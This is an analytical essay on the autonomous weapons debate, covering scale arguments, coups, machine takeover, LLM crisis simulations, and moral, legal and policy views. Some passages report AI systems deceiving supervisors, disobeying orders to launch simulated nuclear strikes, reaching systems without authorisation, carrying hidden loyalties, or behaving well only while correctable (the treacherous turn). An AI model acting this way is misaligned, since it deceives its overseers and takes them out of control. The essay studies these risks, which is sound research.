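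Russell based his argument about scale on how software companies grow. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees, he told Crowder, because its software repeats the same steps for each customer, and a company that needs more capacity can buy more machines. Similarly, once a machine can kill without a person's decision, its owner can kill as many people as he has weapons for. Russell argued to the House of Lords committee that such weapons could be as destructive as a hydrogen bomb but spread like small arms, noting that some 100 million AK-47s are already outside government hands. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, they could pick out people by ethnicity, sex or age and leave the city intact. He imagined they might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, but gave no calculation, and a drone that can recognise faces contains much more than a mine.

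A rough calculation shows how much of this depends on taking people out of the loop. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 drones that fly and find targets by themselves, and each makes one attack. If an operator must look at a picture for 30 seconds before approving each attack, the number of operators needed is the number of drones times 30 seconds, divided by the length of the assault in seconds. If operators can only veto attacks, suppose each watches 50 drones. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

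| Arrangement | Attacks spread over one hour | All attacks within one minute |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 84 operators, with 30 seconds for each attack | 5,000 operators, with 30 seconds for each attack |
| On the loop | 200 operators, with 72 seconds for each attack | 200 operators, with 1.2 seconds for each attack |
| Out of the loop | 1 person to launch | 1 person to launch |

The argument holds for a sudden assault. Few groups can assemble 5,000 operators, and 200 people would have only 1.2 seconds for each attack, which is too short for real supervision. If a drone can see its target for only ten seconds, no number of operators is enough, because each needs 30 seconds. But an attacker who can take an hour needs only 84 helpers, even if a person approves every killing. Most of the saving in labour comes from letting drones fly and search on their own, and a rule requiring human approval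 would still allow that.

Russell concedes that autonomy adds little for someone with only a few dozen drones, who may as well use human pilots because they will fly them better for the time being. He therefore wants a treaty mainly to prevent mass production, and compares it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has kept large quantities of chemical weapons off the market although the recipes are easy to find.

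Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on military AI, made the best-known reply. In an article that his think tank, CNAS (2017), republished in part, he called *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he thought the film needed and considered questionable at best: that governments would mass-produce small drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments would be unable to keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks.

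In his answers to Crowder, which deal mostly with defence, Russell said he knew of no effective countermeasure, though he admitted that he knew nothing about classified work. He said a naval laser could shoot down only one fairly large drone at a time, makers could protect drones against electromagnetic pulses, and defensive swarms would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attack might come. Scharre's point about mass production is harder to answer, because Russell's own concession implies that the terrorist's massacre depends on mass production. Some government would first have to order these weapons in very large numbers and then lose control of them. This has happened with rifles but not with most advanced munitions, so the scenario depends on whether armies come to treat such drones as cheap, expendable equipment.

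### Soldiers who cannot refuse

The Next Web's *This fictional video about AI-powered weapons* quotes the executive in *Slaughterbots*, who complains in his sales pitch that people "get emotional, disobey orders, aim high". Anyone worried about tyranny would consider soldiers who aim high a safeguard.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that people who want to seize power would no longer need the cooperation of many others if AI systems could fight, plan and administer a country. Until now they have needed it, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds or to join a plot. The report describes three routes. A head of state could fill the army with AI systems openly loyal to him, someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, or a small group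 could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup.

Dictators have usually found enough obedient policemen, so the safeguard that robots would remove, human refusal, is not a very reliable one. A robot force also needs technicians, suppliers and somebody to pay for it, and any of these can withdraw their help. Davidson and his co-authors can reply that a few hundred technicians are easier to select and watch than a few hundred thousand soldiers, and that AI may eventually replace the technicians as well. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how capable one expects AI to become, since nobody could run a police state with today's radar-hunting munitions.

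Their remedies differ from the campaign's, because requiring a human to approve every shot would not stop a ruler whose operators are loyal. They propose that developers build systems that refuse to help with a coup, check those systems for hidden loyalties, and give more than one party access to the best models. But people who fear that machines will escape command may also object to a weapon that can refuse its commander's unlawful orders.

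### A machine that takes power

The argument that AI could take over starts from the possibility that a system will disobey people. Developers cannot fully specify or inspect the goals of the systems they train, so a system may acquire a goal they did not intend. It is more likely to achieve almost any such goal if nobody switches it off. A capable enough system may therefore behave well while people can still correct it and stop once they cannot, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. By then, armed forces under pressure to act quickly may have connected it to their weapons.

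*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, classes the treacherous turn as a risk of misaligned systems and autonomous weapons as a risk of misuse by people. The separation makes sense, because a munition that compares a radio signal with a list has no goals that could conflict with its owner's. A guest essay in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* similarly argued that films blame an evil machine, while the real threat is war between people.

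On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Scharre said that robots that build other robots and launch them on their own were not "in the cards anytime in the near future". He added that a person is always involved at some level. This is a good answer for present weapons, but the argument is about much more capable systems, and his answer does not settle what those would do.

Another objection is that such a system, even if it existed, would not need autonomous weapons. A machine that could outwit the people who run an army could also deceive them into giving orders, hire people or break into other systems. Banning autonomous weapons would take away only one of its means. Those who fear a takeover can still argue for a ban, since an AI with direct access to weapons would have fewer people to deceive.

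Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find that writers on the subject often don't explain clearly how losing control of an AI system would cause people to lose their influence over the world. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause people to lose it. A flash war would be an example, because two governments that wanted peace would fail to get it even though no machine had taken over. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems without authorisation, so the risk of software exceeding its instructions is no longer only theoretical.

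### Language models in simulated crises

An AI system can influence a war without controlling weapons. RAND (2020) pointed out in a paper on nuclear risk that such a system could advise people on escalation without any connection to the launchers. Researchers have therefore tested how language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave as leaders or advisers in invented crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public statement of intent and an actual move. The statement did not have to match the move, which the model picked from descriptions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. To represent accidents, the program occasionally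 replaced a move with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose move it had replaced.

The tournament consisted of 21 games and 329 turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents intensified its already extreme moves. No model ever took any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after a nuclear threat or strike only a quarter of the time.

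Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This result is the most relevant to the argument from speed, although the deadlines limited only the number of turns, and a model could still take as long as it needed for each decision. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

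Xu and colleagues tested disobedience more directly in 2025, in experiments with 12 models that Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Some models deceived people without being instructed to and launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. These results are evidence for the first step of the takeover argument, that a capable system may ignore an order. They are not evidence for the later steps, because disobeying within a single scenario does not show that a model can hide a plan for months or hold on to power.

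In an earlier experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented countries for a simulated 14 days, with 27 possible actions. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, though violent actions remained less common than peaceful ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews this and later work, including a comparison in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Aggression therefore varies with the model. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, they found that the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

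Experiments like these can show that a particular model will take an action under particular instructions. They also make it easier to compare conditions than games with human players, who are expensive and remember the last game. But they are poor evidence of how often a model would take the same action in a real crisis. Payne told his models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and gave every game a winner, and both choices may have encouraged boldness. His tournament had no human players for comparison. Nobody died when a model chose badly, and no cabinet, general or ally could object. The munitions that armies have the most reason to let attack without human approval, such as those that hunt radars, do not need a language model, so these experiments are better evidence of the advice a leader might receive than of what a weapon will do after launch.

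## The view that no machine should decide to kill a person

Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that people lose control when they hand the decision to kill to a machine, even if it then does exactly what they wanted. They do not expect the machine to disobey. Suppose an army takes the munition that hunts radars and replaces its receiver with a camera and software that recognises people carrying rifles. The crew sends it over a valley, and in the fourth hour it finds an enemy soldier, classifies him correctly and kills him. The munition has worked perfectly and harmed no civilian, but these opponents would still say that the army had done something wrong.

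Human Rights Watch (2012) made an early case for this view in *Losing Humanity*, a report published a few months before the campaign began. It asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons in advance, because the weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain killing and because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they did.

The following April, Christof Heyns took up the question in a report for the UN (2013). As special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, he was an independent expert who investigated unlawful killing. He wrote that "sentient robots" were "not currently in the picture" and that autonomy in a robot is nothing like free will. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban, but Heyns asked only for national moratoria on testing, producing and using the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. When he presented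 the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, he warned of "mechanical slaughter". According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), states had never before discussed these weapons in an international forum.

### Killing by calculation

Heyns asked whether it might be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when, even if robots could obey the law of war and using them would save lives on average. The question covers enemy fighters as well as civilians, so it applies to the man on the path, even though any opposing soldier could lawfully shoot him.

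The argument for this view is that a person has to make the decision to kill and "internalize" its consequences. A soldier can decide not to fire, and has to live with having killed someone if he does, whereas the munition's software attacks whenever the image matches. Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have the power of life and death over people. He cited the philosopher Robert Sparrow's comparison of such killing to exterminating vermin, which suggested to Heyns "some kind of mechanized pesticide".

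Heyns's conclusion was conditional. He wrote that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide to kill, nothing else can justify using them, however competent they are. He also said that anyone who wanted to deploy such weapons should have to prove that a specific use was acceptable, which would be pointless if he had already ruled out every use. In a rebuttal of 16 objections to a ban, Human Rights Watch (2016) quoted his sentence without the condition. By then Heyns had called for a ban himself, so the quotation fits his later view better than his report.

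Human Rights Watch divided the moral case into three arguments. The first is that machines lack compassion and "prudential judgment", the ability to apply a general principle sensibly to a case nobody foresaw. The second is based on the dignity of every human being, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises in its opening. It holds that a thing that cannot understand the value of a life should not decide to end one. The third, about moral agency, is that only someone who could be at fault for a killing should be able to choose it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would automate moral decisions about targeting and firing. Human Rights Watch replied that a machine with such software would still be following an algorithm and could not be at fault for anything.

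The argument from compassion, unlike the other two, depends on whether people show mercy in war. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire, but Heyns cited military experts who find that killing generally becomes easier with distance, and many of the people autonomous weapons would replace are already far from their targets.

Heyns also offered a weaker, historical argument. Leaders who had personally made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. He thought the nearly 70 years without a global war that followed could be understood as a result of insisting on human responsibility for killing. But those leaders had not approved individual shots. A president who sent autonomous weapons to war would be making the same kind of decision they made, and would have the same reasons to regret it.

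### Death by shell and mine

An obvious objection is that killing with older weapons is no more respectful. A gunner fires at map coordinates several kilometres away without seeing anyone there or weighing any individual life. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the war has ended. If dignity requires someone to consider the victim, much of modern warfare already violates it, and killing the man on the path with a shell would show him no more respect.

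Defenders of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with mines. Heyns, following the philosopher Peter Asaro, wrote that states banned landmines partly because machines should not have power over life and death. If so, the landmine ban is a precedent for banning autonomous weapons. But elsewhere in the same report, Heyns listed the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty among the prohibitions based on a weapon's indiscriminate effects. That is the more common explanation, and the treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, although they also kill without a human decision.

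The comparison with shells needs a different reply. Somebody chose to fire the shell at a particular place and moment, and could have refused. Human Rights Watch argued that a decision to deploy a fully autonomous weapon is not equivalent to a decision to attack. That is convincing for the munition that circled for hours, because its crew knew nothing about the man on the path when they launched it. It is less convincing if scouts have just seen enemy soldiers in a trench and the munition needs one minute to get there, because that crew knows as much as the gunner does. The two weapons therefore differ in how much time passes and how much the crew knows, which are matters of degree. So this reply supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search, but not a ban on every weapon that selects its own target.

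Heyns faced a similar difficulty when he argued that robots would make war too easy for the side that owned them. Critics pointed out that high-altitude bombing also spares the attacker's soldiers. He answered that autonomous weapons take existing problems "to their factual and legal extreme". One could defend the dignity argument in the same way, by calling shellfire bad and delegated killing worse, but that means giving up the claim that the new weapons are wrong in a way no earlier weapon was.

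A better reply is that the munition with the camera sorts people by their appearance and kills those who match, whereas a shell does not pick anyone out. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, objected to this in a position paper dated 19 November 2026. *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, by the journalist Daniel Payne, reported that the Holy See argued AI had made war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data". A sniper sorts people too, usually by their uniforms, but he may notice that a man is weeping or carrying a child and take that into account, even though no instruction mentioned it. This reply identifies a wrong that shellfire does not share, but it applies only to weapons that recognise people. It gives no reason to object to a munition that homes in on a radar, even though the radar's crew may die as well.

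### Distinction and proportionality

The legal argument is that a machine could mistakenly attack people the law protects. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and also from enemies who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A camera may detect a rifle without showing that the man holding it is about to throw it down and surrender. In many civil wars and insurgencies fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge people by what they are doing and what they seem to intend.

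Heyns did not think humans always do this better. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. He concluded that autonomous weapons would comply with the law in some situations and not in others. A system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

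The rule of proportionality requires a harder judgement. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Software might estimate how many people are standing near an ammunition truck, but the value of destroying the truck changes. Destroying it may justify a risk to two bystanders an hour before an enemy offensive, but no risk to them once the enemy unit has agreed to surrender, even though the scene looks the same on camera. Lawyers ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and Human Rights Watch argued that the judgement must fit conditions at the moment of the attack. A commander who decided at launch would be relying on a programmer's guess about those conditions.

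Opponents of a ban replied that programmers might one day write algorithms to assess military advantage, and that until then armies could limit the weapons to deserts, the deep sea and the interception of rockets. Human Rights Watch answered the second point by noting that defenders of cluster munitions had also described lawful strikes on isolated desert targets, but armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison shows that armies may not keep to the safe cases voluntarily, but it is a weaker argument against a treaty that would require them to.

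The first point has become harder to dismiss. In 2016, Human Rights Watch considered it "not credible" to assume that anyone would find a way to replicate human judgement about who is a fighter, and cited experts who doubted that artificial intelligence would ever work well enough. AI systems have since become much better at interpreting images and situations. A small munition may still be unable to recognise a surrender through smoke, but a permanent ban needs a stronger basis than a prediction that software will not improve enough.

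Asaro's legal argument does not depend on such a forecast. According to Heyns's UN report, Asaro held that the law of war implicitly requires a person to make the decision to use lethal force, and that nobody may delegate this decision to an automated process. On this view, any killing that a machine decides on is arbitrary and so violates the right to life, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person. In a 2012 article quoted in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Asaro added that the person must have enough time to deliberate, have suitable training and information, and be accountable for the result. An operator with about one second for each attack would not meet these requirements, even if she were formally in control.

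Few treaty texts directly support Asaro's argument, because their drafters were not thinking about machines. Heyns pointed to the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires combatants "to be commanded by a person". But an officer who launches a munition could claim to be commanding it. Asaro's argument therefore works better as a proposal for what the law should require than as proof of what it already requires.

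Outside war, the law is stricter. Human Rights Watch noted that under human rights law police may kill only to protect life, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. The software would have to assess each person's behaviour every time, because being a member of an enemy force does not make anyone a target.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Suppose the munition mistakes two men carrying a stretcher for a team with a rocket launcher and kills them. Human Rights Watch argued that probably nobody could be punished. A crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and the munition has no mind. The commander did not order an attack on stretcher bearers. The programmer did not intend one and may have been unable to foresee it.

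The law holds commanders responsible for crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known that a subordinate would commit them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to a machine. The killing of the stretcher bearers is a malfunction and not a crime by the machine, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Even if he suspected a problem, he might have lost contact with the munition, and he could not punish it afterwards.

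The victims' families would struggle to win a lawsuit, because governments are usually immune from suits over their conduct of a war. American law extends this protection to companies that build a weapon to the military's specifications without misleading it. A fund that paid every victim regardless of fault would help the families, but no one would be held responsible.

Heyns called the result a possible "responsibility vacuum" and thought a weapon that made responsibility impossible should be unlawful. But he thought states might solve the problem by naming the responsible person before each use, dividing responsibility among several people, or requiring recordings of every attack and reviewing them whenever someone died.

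Devitt has developed the idea of fixing responsibility in advance. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first work with a weapon in training and simulation, slowing down its decisions to examine each one. They would then sign an "advance control directive" setting out what the weapon may do and who answers for it.

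Such a document would make it easy to find someone to blame, but the blame might not be fair. Devitt herself holds that people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet that standard. Her proposal could therefore work for a munition with a narrow and well-tested set of targets. But if a weapon behaved in ways that surprised even its testers, the signature would only shift the blame to a commander who could not have foreseen the result.

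The accountability gap also matters much less if the weapon makes no mistakes, because then there is no unlawful killing to punish. Heyns saw that a moral version of the problem would remain. An army lawfully killed the man on the path, but no individual decided that he should die.

### The public conscience

Campaigners have also appealed to the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In its modern form, it keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Heyns connected humanity to human control of weapons when he warned that "taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop."

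Critics regard the Martens Clause as a safety net for rare gaps in the law, and think existing rules on distinction and proportionality already cover autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch replied that those rules cover them only in general terms, which leaves a gap. It described a bolder reading of the clause, under which a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone, and a more cautious one, under which the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules in cases of doubt. As evidence of the public conscience, it cited opinion polls and statements by governments, Nobel laureates and religious leaders.

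The best precedent for relying on the Martens Clause is the ban on blinding lasers. Experts at a series of Red Cross meetings largely agreed that such lasers would offend humanity and public conscience. Human Rights Watch says this shared horror helped bring about the ban, even though the experts did not all think the lasers broke existing law. But states still had to write a protocol, so the precedent shows that an appeal to conscience can help produce a ban and counts against the idea that the clause can replace one. The "principles of humanity" could also support the case for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch takes them to require compassion and the ability to protect, and a weapon without compassion might still protect civilians better than frightened soldiers do.

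### What the Red Cross would prohibit

Since 2021 the ICRC has used most of these arguments to justify the partial ban it proposes, which covers two kinds of weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand or foresee. The reasons for banning these are mainly legal, because a commander cannot judge an attack, or fairly answer for it, without knowing roughly what the weapon will do. The second is weapons that target people, where the ethical objection to letting machines choose victims matters most. Devitt notes that the ICRC insists on effective supervision of the weapons it would allow, and on the ability to intervene and switch them off.

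This position avoids the difficulty with shells better than a total ban would, and it permits the naval and air defence systems that many militaries already own. Oddly, though, it would let an autonomous munition attack a tank and kill the three people inside, but not attack one of them after he had climbed out. If the wrong is that nobody chose each particular death, the crew are wronged inside the tank too. The ICRC's line makes more sense as a way of preventing mistakes, because a tank, like a radar, reliably stays a military target, while a person does not.

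### From dignity to survival

Popes and United Nations officials have made the same case in 2026, often in language that suggests a larger danger, as Pope Francis did in 2024. He said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", which is the position of Heyns and Human Rights Watch. He also warned that humanity would face "a future without hope" if people were doomed "to depend on the choices of machines", which is closer to the fear of rule by machines. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) calls the first statement a warning about an "existential threat", although it concerns the killing of a single person.

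Leo XIV, his successor, published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. Its discussion of weapons is mostly about responsibility. Leo wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and he asked for clearly defined responsibility at every stage from design to use. The Spokesman-Review's *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026) reports that he went further when he presented the text, expressing concern that some autonomous weapons had advanced "practically beyond any human reach to govern them". That could mean that regulation has fallen behind, or that owners can no longer control their weapons. The headline suggests the second meaning, but the dignity argument doesn't depend on owners losing control.

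At the same event, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared the task with nuclear disarmament. Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes the speech, in which he also described AI as a possible "instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The fear that the people who own the machines will dominate others is different from the concern that a soldier killed by a machine dies without dignity.

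Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal on 25 August, when a spokeswoman read it out at a UN (2026) briefing in Geneva. They warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously. The text published by the ICRC gave their reasons as harm to civilians, weaker legal protection and the difficulty of establishing who was responsible for errors, and did not use the word "dignity". They added that engineers who develop these systems had raised the alarm, and that future generations would ask whether leaders had acted before the weapons "proliferated beyond control", a phrase that describes the spread of the weapons rather than the weapons themselves. The broad language was not new, since their earlier appeal, which the ICRC published as *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, had already asked for rules "to protect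 humanity". PBS pointed out that the renewed appeal did not call for a blanket ban, and that the two organisations had not confirmed any use of such weapons on the battlefield.

On 30 October Leo urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, according to Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*. He feared that giving AI systems legal personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave the people they harmed to confront "a faceless entity". This is the accountability argument, which does not depend on machines rebelling.

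The Holy See's paper of 19 November combined both ways of speaking. It argued that machines can only calculate, while moral judgement involves conscience and recognising others as people. It also told governments to act "before it is too late" because "life and coexistence amongst peoples" were at stake. The Holy See's standard had become more practical. In 2015 it had said it was immoral to use any weapon whose behaviour "we cannot completely control", a test that many ordinary weapons would fail. In 2026 it asked for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", a binding agreement to regulate autonomous weapons, and a moratorium on developing them until states had concluded that agreement. Heyns had asked for a similar pause in 2013.

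## The view that the fear is misplaced and a ban would cost lives

The roboticist Ronald Arkin supported the moratorium that Heyns proposed in 2013, but he hoped armies would eventually use the weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argued that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. If so, he wrote, there might be a moral duty to use them, and a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also oppose a ban, mostly because they think it would fail. The United States and Russia have used parts of these arguments, and both voted against a call for negotiations in October 2026.

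### Machines without fear or anger

Arkin starts from how badly people behave in war. He writes that soldiers commit crimes to avenge dead comrades, because their orders are unclear or their training is poor, and sometimes because they enjoy killing. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, about a tenth of whom said they had mistreated civilians. That figure includes needless damage to property and hitting or kicking people, so it is weak evidence of how often soldiers shoot the wrong person.

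Like Heyns, Arkin thinks a robot could take risks that a frightened soldier would not. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, for example, a robot can wait to find out whether the driver is a bomber or just confused, because the army would lose only a machine. He adds that robots could have better sensors than people, would feel no fear or anger, and could combine information from many sources faster. They could also report crimes by the troops around them.

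He also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress notice only what fits with what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, while the ship's computer recorded the aircraft climbing.

Arkin's proposal is narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. In a later article, Arkin (2015) recommended autonomous weapons only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the demilitarised zone between the Koreas. He would use them in intense wars between states, where they would encounter fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. They would always operate alongside soldiers who could override them. He also said he would not oppose a ban if the technology could not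 reduce civilian deaths.

His best argument, however, does not require autonomy. The robot at the checkpoint can wait just as long if a soldier controls it by radio from a distant bunker, because the soldier is in no danger either. Autonomy helps only if the radio link fails or the decision cannot wait for a person, and in the second case the robot cannot wait either. Losing the link is a real problem. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. A robot that lost contact could hold its fire, but then the enemy could disable it with a jammer.

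The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose comparison with exterminating vermin Heyns had cited, accepts more of this case than most opponents do. *Robots and respect* argues that the ethical case for letting robots choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. Sparrow still considers the practice wrong, because he thinks the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians does not depend only on consequences. If he is right, proof that robots killed fewer civilians would not be enough to justify using them. But he would then have to say how many extra civilian deaths are acceptable to keep a person in charge of each killing.

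### What tests and combat have shown

Nobody has yet had to make that choice, because there is little evidence that robots would be safer. Arkin called his own work "baby-steps" and had tested a prototype only in simulation. His ethical governor was meant to withhold fire unless the robot's orders required an attack and no rule of war forbade it. A simulation can show that software applies such rules correctly once civilians have been identified. Identifying civilians, or people trying to surrender, is harder, and Arkin listed it among the "profound technological challenges" that remained.

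Automated defences have been used in combat for decades, and Arkin cites them as proof that autonomous weapons already exist. Phalanx, a gun on warships, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. The Patriot, a ground-based system, does much the same with longer-range interceptors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew believed the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. The crew of the Vincennes had made the opposite mistake, overlooking correct information from their ship's computer.

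These weapons mostly fire at objects in the sky, so their record says little about whether a machine could tell a farmer from a fighter. There seems to be no published trial that compares autonomous weapons with soldiers at this task in conditions like combat. Even a good test result might not carry over to a war. Suppose that software classifies 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians correctly in a test, and an army then uses it in two places:

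| Place | Fighters it attacks | Civilians it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Valley with 10 fighters and 1,000 civilians | About 10 | About 10 |
| Front line with 1,000 fighters and 10 civilians | About 990 | Probably none |

The figures are invented, but they show why Arkin wanted to keep such robots out of counterinsurgencies. Half the people attacked in the valley would be civilians, even though the software was as accurate there as in the test. In practice it would probably be less accurate, because the enemy would learn how it identified targets and try to fool it.

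Claims about precision have a similar weakness. Arkin compares autonomous weapons with precision-guided munitions, whose use in cities he says Human Rights Watch once treated as a moral imperative. A guided bomb is precise if it lands close to the point somebody chose, but it can still kill a family if that person chose the wrong house. An autonomous weapon has to choose the target as well as hit it, and better guidance does not help with the choice.

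Defensive weapons are not safe everywhere either. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* describes a hypothetical swarm that attacks only enemy drones and finds them amid a crowd of civilians. If the swarm has to act faster than a person can approve its attacks, it may dive into the crowd.

The evidence of benefit to civilians is therefore strongest for weapons that the ICRC's partial ban would still allow, such as missile defences, and weakest for weapons that would clear rooms or hunt snipers, which the ban would forbid because they target people. A partial ban would not remove any demonstrated benefit to civilians, but it would remove the chance to find out whether Arkin was right.

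### Why Anderson and Waxman expect a ban to fail

Anderson and Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably reach the battlefield, but in small steps. A munition that hunts radars shows how this could happen without any one change looking like a decision to hand killing over to a machine. At first, its operator approves each attack. Then the software ranks the radars it finds, and the operator approves the top three together. When the enemy starts jamming the link, the army lets the munition finish an attack that the operator has begun to review. A year later, it is allowed to attack any radar of that type within a kilometre of the first.

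A ban would have to prohibit one of these steps and permit the one before it, though the difference might be a single software setting. An inspector examining the munition could not tell whether it would wait for approval in a war. Governments that take the law seriously would probably comply, while others could cheat. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman propose that states gradually adapt the existing rules as the technology develops.

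The New Republic's *Armed Robots* argues that it would be morally wrong not to seek whatever reductions in harm automation can bring, and "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what it might offer. It accepts that autonomous weapons might need special regulation but rejects a ban, and it accuses the ban's supporters of conjuring up "cartoonish 'killer robots'."

Gradual change makes a ban harder to write, but it is also a reason to want one. An army that reviews each small step separately may approve all of them without anyone asking whether the overall result is acceptable. Treaties can also set limits on technologies that differ only by degree. The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these lasers can also damage eyes.

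Anderson (2017) later asked why states wanted a treaty so urgently for weapons that were "merely hypothetical" when they showed little interest in one for cyber-weapons, which existed and were spreading. His point about cyber-weapons is fair, but Arkin, who also opposed an immediate ban, said that autonomous weapons were already in service. They disagreed because they defined the weapons differently. If the weapons are hypothetical, no army would lose any under a ban, which should make it easier to agree on. But if Phalanx and the Patriot count as autonomous weapons, a ban would remove defences that protect crews and cities unless its supporters exempted them.

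### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States already had a policy on autonomous weapons when most governments first discussed them. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps the directive's central rule that designers must make sure commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

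The directive does not define "appropriate". The rule does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander could satisfy it by carefully choosing where, when and against what to launch. Under the directive, as in the Geneva talks, a munition sent against any radar of a certain model counts as autonomous, but the directive classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the particular radars.

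Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. They must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for more instructions. The rules also require legal reviews and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision do not need the senior review if they fire only at objects. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

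Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. The former official whose office wrote the revision said in War on the Rocks that people had misread the original. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the weapons were forbidden.

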